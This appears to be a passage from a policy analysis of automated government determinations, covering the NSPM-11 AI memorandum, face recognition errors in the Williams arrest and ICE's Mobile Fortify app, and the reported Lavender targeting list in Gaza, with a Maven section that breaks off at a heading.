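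The framework was stricter about immigration, prohibiting AI from making the final determination of a person's immigration classification, including decisions on asylum and entry. AI could contribute to such a decision, but the framework presumed that use to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. An officer who approved every machine recommendation unread might have technically complied with the ban, but the high-impact duties were meant to cover that kind of reliance. These rules covered only AI in national security systems, so most ordinary immigration software fell under OMB's rules.

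### NSPM-11

President Trump replaced this approach on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum behind the framework and "associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because officials wrote the framework to carry out the Biden memorandum. The explicit ban on unlabelled AI-only reports therefore lapsed, as did the ban on final immigration determinations. NGA may keep its label. Directive 203 still requires analysts to describe their methods, which is a good argument for disclosing that a machine wrote the text.

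NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command for meeting obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The accuracy of a report comes under a different heading, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and requires agencies to test them.

NSPM-11 left the detailed rules to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which had 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's memorandum for the rest of government. If it adopted M-25-21's high-impact duties, it could restore much of what the framework had required. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee mainly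 to coordinate cyber defences, and the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence take part through their chief information officers. That makes the committee well placed to write rules on security and testing, but the quality of analysis is less obviously within its remit.

No public copy of the policy had appeared by early December 2026. The officials may still have met their deadline, because NSPM-11 doesn't order them to publish the policy and the administration has kept similar documents private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that by the beginning of August the White House had finalised a separate framework for testing the most advanced commercial models, but had still not released it. According to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), the Director of National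 Intelligence's office was working on its own AI framework in March, mainly to speed up adoption.

### Does accountability replace the old safeguards?

The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals moved ahead. Not all supporters of the memorandum think it puts speed ahead of safety. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says it requires both speed and safeguards, with testing inside government and a way to cut off systems that go wrong. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and believes that keeping commanders answerable is the right way to govern military AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even reads the administration's June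 directives as a turn towards caution after its earlier hands-off approach to AI companies.

The privacy group EPIC disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little idea how, whereas the 2024 framework listed prohibited uses and specific safeguards. EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover many noncitizens as well. This matters particularly for immigration, where most of the people affected are noncitizens and a specific ban no longer applies.

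Horowitz shares some of the critics' doubts. An accountability system works only if the people who enforce it respect checks and balances, and Horowitz questions whether the public will trust this White House to do so. Both former officials want Congress to stay involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the main safeguards into law.

EPIC is right that a general duty can't replace a specific one. An agency head can take responsibility for a false report, but can't explain how the error happened unless the agency knows which parts a machine wrote, what material it used and who read the result. Under the 2024 framework, agencies had to assess and test a high-impact use before relying on it. Accountability under NSPM-11 may apply only after a mistake, and many intelligence mistakes are never discovered.

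The protections that disappeared with the framework were limited, though. Agencies classified their own uses of AI, could grant themselves waivers, and sent their inventories to the White House rather than publishing them. Nobody outside the agencies could confirm that an unlabelled report had a human author. The new policy could improve on both sets of rules by requiring agencies to record what people and machines each contributed to a report, even when an analyst signs it.

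## Face recognition: from investigative lead to "definitive" match

Officers who use face recognition are often much closer to the evidence than readers of intelligence reports, because they can question the person, look at documents or take fingerprints before relying on the result. American police forces have rules that call for such checks, but a wrongful arrest in Detroit shows that a check can add almost nothing. US immigration officers now carry a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, and a member of Congress says officials told his committee that officers may ignore documents that contradict the app's result.

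### What a face search returns

Face recognition software finds a face in a photo and converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Developers train the software so that two photos of the same person produce similar templates. The software compares two photos by calculating how similar their templates are.

A one-to-one comparison tests a claimed identity, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. A one-to-many search starts without a name and compares one photo, the probe, with every photo in a database, the gallery, which it ranks by similarity. Some systems return a fixed number of candidates, so they always produce a best match, even when the gallery has no photo of the right person. Others return only faces that score above a threshold, but a stranger who looks enough like the person in the probe can still pass it. In both cases,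 the operator can't tell from the result whether the right person was in the gallery.

False matches become more common as the gallery grows. If it holds *N* photos of other people, and each has a chance *f* of wrongly passing the threshold, then

expected false matches per search = *N* × *f*

| Gallery | *f* = one in a million | *f* = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passport photo | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
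| 300 passengers on a flight | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| 200 million images | 200 | 0.2 |

A threshold that works very well at a departure gate can therefore be useless in a national search. The calculation is simplified because it treats every stranger as equally likely to match. In practice, relatives and people of similar age and appearance match more often.

Even with a false match rate of one in a billion comparisons, a search of 200 million images has about an 18% chance of producing at least one false match. Suppose officers scan 1,000 people with such a system. If a person's photo is in the gallery, the software finds it and ranks it first 95% of the time.

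| People scanned whose photo is in the gallery | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 855 | about 26 | 97% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 190 | about 147 | 56% |

The software and threshold are the same in both rows, but a match is much less reliable in the second because most of the people scanned are not in the gallery, so any match for them is wrong. An officer on the street sees one match and doesn't know which row applies.

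### The lead-only rule

A ranked list of lookalikes can still be very useful to a detective who has a photo and no name. If one of ten candidates worked at the shop that was robbed, the detective can start with that person and drop the other nine with little effort. When the FBI opened its national face search to state and local police in the 2010s, it told them to treat candidates as investigative leads, not positive identifications. The US Justice Department included the same rule in a model policy in 2017. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) writes that police departments around the country now say they use face recognition only to generate leads, and that officers should verify identity by other means.

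In June 2020, days after the public learned of Robert Williams's arrest, James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if the police used it alone. His off-the-cuff figure implies a precision of about 4%, close to that of the satellite tool in the first example, and gives a rough idea of how much verification a lead needs.

### From candidate list to arrest warrant

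In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. Security video showed a man in a baseball cap. An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search some 49 million photos, including driving licence photos. According to the ACLU, which later represented Williams, an expired licence photo of him ranked ninth among the candidates, and his current one did not appear.

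The examiner selected Williams and sent Detroit a report with a warning in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest.

Detectives then put Williams's photo in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him. The contractor had seen the theft only on video. A detective used the identification to get an arrest warrant. According to Williams's lawsuit, the warrant request did not disclose that the witness had never seen the thief in person.

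In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software and a witness had both identified Williams by comparing his photo with the same video. If the video made the thief look like Williams, it could mislead them both, so the two identifications were less independent than they looked on paper. The warrant made the evidence look even stronger, because a court had now approved the arrest.

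An actual eyewitness would have been better, but by less than one might expect. In an ordinary line-up, police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as that his car was seen near the shop. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the thief than the other five people in the line-up. A face search picks someone out of millions because he looks like the thief, so an honest witness may well choose him even if he is innocent.

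The effect on the evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of guilt after the line-up = odds before × (chance of being picked if guilty ÷ chance of being picked if innocent)

Suppose there is a 10% chance the suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 40%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises only to about 12%. These rates are invented, but any line-up built from a face search has this weakness. Choosing five fillers who also look like the thief would reduce it but not eliminate it.

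### The settlement and the known arrests

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and paid him $300,000. The settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before officers can put someone identified by face recognition in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime, such as phone records placing them near the scene. The city also agreed to train its officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

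The ban on going straight to a line-up matters most. A rule against arresting people on a search result alone would probably not have protected Williams, because detectives could cite the contractor's identification as additional evidence.

In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face recognition matches in the United States, three of them in Detroit. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. The count has risen since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search and a photo line-up in which the victim picked him, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

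Eight wrongful arrests is a minimum, because a case becomes known only if someone learns that police ran a search and can show that the match was wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to arrests.

### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE has used Mobile Fortify since May 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes a leaked email that told officers to use it to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", which requires a one-to-many search.

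An officer photographs someone with a phone, which sends the image to the Traveler Verification Service, a system CBP built to check travellers. If the search finds no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera and compare them with a DHS database that, according to Stanley, holds records on more than 270 million people. An internal DHS privacy document describes this order of steps. A false face match could therefore keep an officer from reaching the fingerprint check, which is better.

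CBP's airport checks are easier because they can compare a traveller with the passengers booked on a flight. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that Mobile Fortify searches some 200 million images and can return a person's name, date of birth, nationality and "alien number", and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. The manuals it describes list sources that include the State Department, the FBI and state records. But tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that draws on the Guardian, reports that DHS says the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases. The two accounts may both be correct if the app compares faces with a limited set of photos and then looks up the matched name in other records.

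404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people can't refuse a scan and that DHS keeps the photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

The department told the Wall Street Journal that the app is lawful and supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, which summarises the Journal's report, adds that officials credit the app with faster arrests and fewer detentions of people with legal status. They said officers had used it more than 100,000 times. The claimed benefit is plausible, since an officer who quickly finds a valid visa record may let its holder go. But the number of uses doesn't show how many matches were wrong or how many people officers released because of a match.

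A high threshold would help, but street conditions make it harder to use. Stanley cites a study by the US standards agency, NIST, which found that even photos from border crossings cause problems because of head angles, poor contrast and low resolution. Photos taken on the street with a handheld phone will often be worse. Many of the people scanned may also have no photo in the gallery, in which case any match is false. Someone born in the United States who has never travelled abroad is less likely than a recent immigrant to appear in border records. Matches may therefore be least reliable for some of the people ICE has no power to deport.

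Even a correct face match doesn't settle someone's immigration status, because the matched record may be wrong or out of date. Stanley notes that in 2019 a federal court found ICE's databases too unreliable to justify arrests. An appeals court set aside the resulting order in 2020 and sent the case back for further findings, which makes the 2019 ruling weaker evidence.

### Who said "definitive"?

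The claim that ICE treats a match as conclusive comes from Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Belanger's *ICE Is Forcing People to Submit to Face Scans to Verify Citizenship* quotes his statement to 404 Media. Thompson said ICE officials "have told us" that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app indicates that the person is an alien.

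This is Thompson's account of what unnamed officials told his committee, and he presents only the word "definitive" as theirs. Later coverage often doesn't mention that the word comes through Thompson. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, for example, attributes it directly to ICE. DHS responded to the original report by declining "to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", but CBP confirmed that ICE was using the app.

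The Mobile Fortify entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app's output much more modestly, as "possible matches", which suggests an investigative lead. If Thompson's account is accurate, the app in practice makes automated determinations of both identity and immigration status.

Videos from Chicago partly support the account. In one, a teenager says he is a citizen and offers a student ID, and an officer asks a colleague, "can you do facial?" In another, a man says he has already shown identification, and officers insist on scanning him anyway. These officers preferred a scan to a document, but the videos don't show a match overriding proof of citizenship. Belanger also notes it is unclear which app the officers used on the teenager.

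An American citizen in Florida also spent 30 hours in jail because of a mistaken "biometric confirmation of his identity", according to a senators' letter. The case became public in April 2025, before Mobile Fortify's official start date, so it is better evidence of how officials treat biometric matches in general than of the app's errors.

When a birth certificate and a face match disagree, the sensible response is to look for a third piece of evidence, such as fingerprints or a passport record. ICE could reasonably argue that the certificate isn't conclusive either, since it has no photo and could belong to someone else. But letting the officer ignore it removes the one item that might have revealed a false match.

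EPIC (2025) and 24 other groups wrote to DHS that they knew of no other American law enforcement agency with a policy of treating a face match as definitive. They pointed out that CBP, which developed Mobile Fortify, checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match, as does the Transportation Security Administration at airports.

### Two wrong names in Oregon

The Oregon lawsuit that brought ICE's map of targets into court also includes the best-documented error by Mobile Fortify. Officers in Woodburn detained a woman known in court records as M-J-M-A-. According to Biometric Update, an officer photographed her, and the app offered only a "similar person". The officer couldn't tell whether the match was her, and a second search returned somebody else. 404 Media obtained testimony from a CBP official, apparently about the same incident, that the app gave two different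 names for a detained woman, both incorrect.

The officer's doubt suggests that not everyone in the field treats a match as definitive. Despite that doubt and the app's failure to identify her, ICE sent her to a detention centre in Washington State the same day. The app didn't cause the initial detention, because officers had detained her before they scanned her.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai stressed in his February 2026 opinion that an image search could not establish who she was, and that certainty would require at least fingerprinting. His injunction concerns warrantless arrests and leaves ICE free to use the app. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it requires the government to report every 30 days on warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon and to document their circumstances. Those reports could show how often a face search preceded an arrest, if officers record the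 searches.

### Safeguards "in-progress"

In January 2026, when Mobile Fortify had been in use for eight months, DHS classed it as high-impact, a label that requires testing before deployment and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. ICE's inventory entry still listed eight items as "in-progress": pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback. ICE left the app's potential impacts to be identified during the assessment.

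The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes a DHS spokesperson who told MSNBC that any technology the department's agencies use must comply with its oversight framework. The inventory shows that ICE deployed this tool before finishing the required work.

Part of the difficulty is that two agencies share the app. According to ICE's entry, ICE does not own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them. CBP owns and operates them, using the vendor NEC, and the app "simply displays the results to ICE users". Yet Thompson says ICE uses the app in ways CBP never intended or tested. CBP can test how well the models match faces, but the harm from a wrong match depends on what ICE officers do next. SCHUFA and the German banks divided responsibility in a similar way, with SCHUFA producing the score and the banks acting on it.

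DHS once had a directive covering both agencies, dated September 2023, that barred them from using face recognition identification as the sole basis for law or civil enforcement actions. Stanley reports that the directive disappeared from the DHS website early in the Trump administration, with no replacement posted. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, WIRED reported that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after removing department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantling its centralised privacy reviews.

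Opponents have turned to both Congress and the courts. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* describes Thompson's bill, which would restrict the app to ports of entry and require DHS to destroy citizens' images within 12 hours. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026. Their complaint challenges the scanning of children and other citizens without consent or individual suspicion, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. In a separate case, a federal court refused an emergency order to stop officers from collecting biometrics from people who observe and record immigration enforcement (*Order denying TRO*, 2026). The ruling covered temporary relief and did not decide whether a face match is good enough evidence for an arrest.

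Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE has planned to give local police a face-scanning app that verifies immigration status, and that more than a thousand agencies could get it. An earlier CBP app for local police, Mobile Identify, gave officers an instruction either to contact ICE so that it could detain the person or to let the person go. Such an instruction is formally a recommendation, but an officer who can't see the photo or record behind it has little basis for rejecting it.

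DHS completed most of the missing safeguard entries in its July 2026 inventory. FedScoop's account of the inventory doesn't mention Mobile Fortify, and the app is not among the four tools it lists as retired. A completed entry for the app would be an improvement, but it could not make up for testing that should have come before May 2025. A useful entry would give the rate of false matches on photos taken in the street, including photos of people who are not in the gallery.

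### A weak check and an optional one

Detroit's detectives had a rule that a match was only a lead, and they took an extra step, but that step relied on the same video as the search. ICE officers may have independent evidence, such as a birth certificate or passport, but according to Thompson, they can disregard it. Better line-up rules would address Detroit's mistake. At ICE, the first remedy would be a written rule that officers must resolve any conflict between a match and a document before they detain someone, and must release the person if they can't.

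The two agencies also work at different speeds. Ten months passed between the search that produced Williams's name and his arrest, which gave several people time to notice that no other evidence connected him to the theft. None of them stopped the case, perhaps partly because of automation bias. Mobile Fortify returns a match while the officer is holding the phone, and no judge reviews it before a warrantless arrest.

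Detroit left a better record of its error. The lead report, the line-up and the warrant request let Williams's lawyers reconstruct each step, and the city eventually paid him and changed its rules. In Oregon, the two wrong names became known because officials had to testify in a lawsuit. Someone officers question on the street and release may never learn what name the app returned, and someone ICE deports quickly may have no practical chance to find out.

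## Lavender: an Israeli list of suspected militants used for targeting

An air strike cannot be undone, whereas ICE can release someone its app has misidentified. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Israeli officers used software of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the air force bombed many of them at home. +972 investigated with Local Call, a Hebrew-language news site, and relied on six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military rejects the main claims.

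### What the officers described

In earlier wars, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and intelligence staff built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the officers say, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so it didn't know who most of them were.

The officers say Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned from the records of known members, then searched for similar patterns in everyone else's. In an interview, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls this positive-unlabelled learning (Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*). The training data for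 this method includes confirmed militants and people whose status is unknown, but no confirmed civilians. A high score means that someone resembles known militants, but the training data can't show how many civilians also resemble them.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used these features. If it did, the war would have made civilians look more suspicious, because displaced people also change phones and move repeatedly, as GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out.

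Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. He said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said civil defence workers were also labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data.

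About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its general use. After that, the officers say, they treated a mark much like an order and didn't have to examine the reasons for it or the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, the only required check was that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. B. said that hearing the target's voice was enough to confirm this, and that he spent about 20 seconds on each name.

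Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person reached home. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

If this account is right, Lavender made automated determinations of who was a militant. People still authorised the strikes, but they hadn't themselves established that the targets were militants.

### What one error in ten means

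Applied to the whole list, the reported error rate gives

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked.

The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly marked people, so it is not a death toll.

The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many people were wrongly marked. If it contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people, because of sampling error alone. The estimate also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. A lower threshold would probably have included a larger share of civilians.

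The most serious problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 reports that they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a ministry clerk could count as affiliated. If the checkers marked such people as correct, they included people who were not lawful targets, and the real error rate was higher than 10%.

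A small change in the software's error rate would also have greatly changed the number of people wrongly marked. Lavender marked 37,000 people, and the 3,700 it marked wrongly were only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents who were not militants. If a lower threshold raised that rate to one in 200, the number wrongly marked would triple to about 11,300. Checking that each target was a man could not catch any of the men who were wrongly marked.

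### The military's answer

In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of every strike individually. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

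In a longer explanation, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says a person's presence in Lavender cannot by itself justify targeting them. According to the IDF, such tools give analysts nothing they couldn't otherwise find, but make their work more accurate by bringing the relevant sources together. The IDF updated the page in October 2026 without changing this position.

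### The Gospel

The military is more open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) than about Lavender. The Gospel proposes buildings and other physical objects, while Lavender concerns people. The IDF says the Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should research, so its stated role is to help analysts prioritise. The analyst must then examine the suggestion independently, and an intelligence officer must approve any resulting target.

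Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said the system produced 100 targets in one day in May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. GreatReporter notes that these figures count targets produced, not targets bombed. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel was helping it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

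An analyst needs different evidence for the two tools. A building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and surveillance can sometimes show rockets being moved into it. Membership of a secret organisation is much harder to observe. The army can also warn people to leave a building before it strikes, but it can't do that when the target is one of the people inside.

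### Where the accounts conflict

Most of the military's answer describes its rules, such as what analysts must do and what a database entry cannot justify, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks in late 2023. Both accounts could be true if staff broke the rules under pressure, except that the officers say the army approved the shortcut and the military says its rules never allowed one.

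| Question | The officers | The military | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender predict who is a militant? | It scores almost every resident | It is a database that cross-references sources | Design documents and a sample of its entries |
| Did analysts examine each junior suspect independently? | They often checked only that the target was a man | The rules require it for every target | Logs of the files each analyst opened, for how long, and which names they rejected |
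| Did the army approve reliance on the marks? | Yes, about two weeks into the war | The rules do not permit it | The orders in force in October and November 2023, and the report on the sample check |
| Did commanders weigh civilian harm case by case? | Each junior suspect had a fixed allowance | Yes, for every strike | The approval file for each strike |

The logs would be the most useful of these records. If about one marked person in ten was not a militant, analysts who examined each case properly should have rejected a similar share of the names. A rejection rate near zero in the logs would support the officers' account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

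On the first question, some evidence supports the officers' account. +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, although he stressed that people make the decisions. The tool he described was used in the 2021 fighting, and +972 doesn't report that he called it Lavender. But the lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist, unless it had since abandoned the tool.

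The 20-second figure is less certain than many retellings suggest. Rehak describes it as the maximum for each target, while *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, describes it as the army's average. It comes from B., a senior officer who was describing his own work at one stage, before a separate examination of the likely civilian harm. It is good evidence of how he worked. Several sources said the rules required only a check of the target's sex, so that claim is better supported.

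The sources also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's general use about two weeks into the war, and that some weeks later officers entered everyone it had marked into the tracking software. If E. is right, many early strikes on junior militants came before that approval, and fewer of them depended on Lavender alone.

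### From "probably a member" to "lawful target"

Under the law of armed conflict, the parties must always distinguish civilians from military targets. Members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Belonging to Hamas's civilian administration does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

A high score is therefore only a first step. Someone still has to establish that:

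- the person belongs to the military wing;
- the person has not surrendered, been disabled by wounds or qualified for protection as a medic;
- the person at the chosen location really is the one on the list;
- the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage;
- no feasible change of time, place or weapon would reduce that harm.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reports about Lavender as an example without assuming they are accurate. It separates classifying a person as a militant from later identifying and locating that person. Errors at the two steps combine. If, to use an invented figure, the classification and the tracking are each right 90% of the time, the chance that a strike is aimed at a real militant who is there is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes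 arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to make sure that the target is military, and must take precautions to limit harm to civilians nearby. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks the verification rule is probably part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The duty plainly covers the commander who approves a strike, and Wolf argues that it also applies to earlier choices, including which features the software uses and where the threshold is set. On this view, an officer who lowered the threshold because targets had run out was making a decision about verification, even if someone else approved every strike.

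"Feasible" lets a military weigh the lives a precaution would save against the time and staff it would take and the targets it would let escape. One intelligence officer used a similar argument to defend the system, saying that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant. The argument is least convincing for junior militants, because killing one usually brings a small military advantage. Delaying the strike therefore loses little, while a mistake kills a civilian and perhaps a whole family. The workload was not impossible either. A hundred analysts could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about nine 40-hour weeks, and Israel's targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI.

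B.'s better argument was that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf agrees that software does not necessarily make more false identifications than people do. To know whether Lavender made fewer, the army would have had to measure its analysts' errors on the same names, and +972 reports no such test.

Woodcock and Rehak go further than Wolf and conclude that Israel's use of Lavender systematically and gravely violated the law. Their strongest legal argument concerns the lack of verification, though it depends on the officers' testimony being true. Some of their numbers are less well supported. They calculate that an allowance of 15 civilians per target means at least 1,500 civilian deaths for 100 targets, but the allowance is a maximum, and some strikes would kill fewer. They also cite 850,000 detections that Elbit, an Israeli arms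 company, reported for Gaza and Lebanon. The interview doesn't show that these came from Lavender or that officers approved them as targets.

### The film and the inquiries

The documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham, a +972 journalist, and Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in September 2026. In it, 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing of Gaza. The title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military again denied letting AI select targets.

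The film adds less about Lavender than viewers might expect from the number of witnesses. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss many subjects, only one of which is an AI system for identifying Hamas members, and that the filmmakers didn't ask the military to respond before release. The filmmakers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

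The evidence about the civilian allowances is stronger. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes a separate investigation that used dozens of military records and traced the change to an order at 1 pm on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks that might kill up to 20 civilians when the targets were low-ranking fighters. The military accepts that it used numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. It says this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive, and that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning. The filmmakers reply that some of their sources took part in final approvals.

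No official inquiry has published the records that would settle these questions. TRT Haber, relaying a later +972 investigation, reports that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had faced trial. It also reports that when the army killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist". If so, each wrongly marked man it killed would appear in the military's files as a success, and nobody could use those files to calculate Lavender's error rate.

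## Maven: American target identification from Somalia to Iran

The Pentagon says openly that it uses AI to help find targets, whereas the Israeli military denies that software identifies militants for it. The Pentagon also says that people make every decision to strike. Its main tool for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir, which also supplies ELITE. American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, and on the first day of that war their missiles hit a primary school in Minab.

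### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. At first, the project used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to pick out people and vehicles so that analysts could prioritise what to look at.

Maven's chief, a Marine colonel named Drew Cukor, wanted more from it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed him every Friday for a year for a book on the project. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to the officers who run operations. Cukor was an intelligence officer himself, and had been infuriated to be using analogue records of roadside bombs, the main killer of American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bypassing the intelligence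 staff has a drawback, though, because they normally ask whether a finding is true.

Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Palantir provided a single screen that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text.

By then the software was already in use abroad. Manson reports that it reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi describes an attack in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who says they were farm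 labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, people then mistook the men inside for a threat.

The first public statement about Maven's role in specific strikes came in February 2024, after American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped identify "where there might be threats". That wording describes a system that flags possible threats. Two years later, Maven was also proposing how to carry out an attack.

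### From sensor to strike

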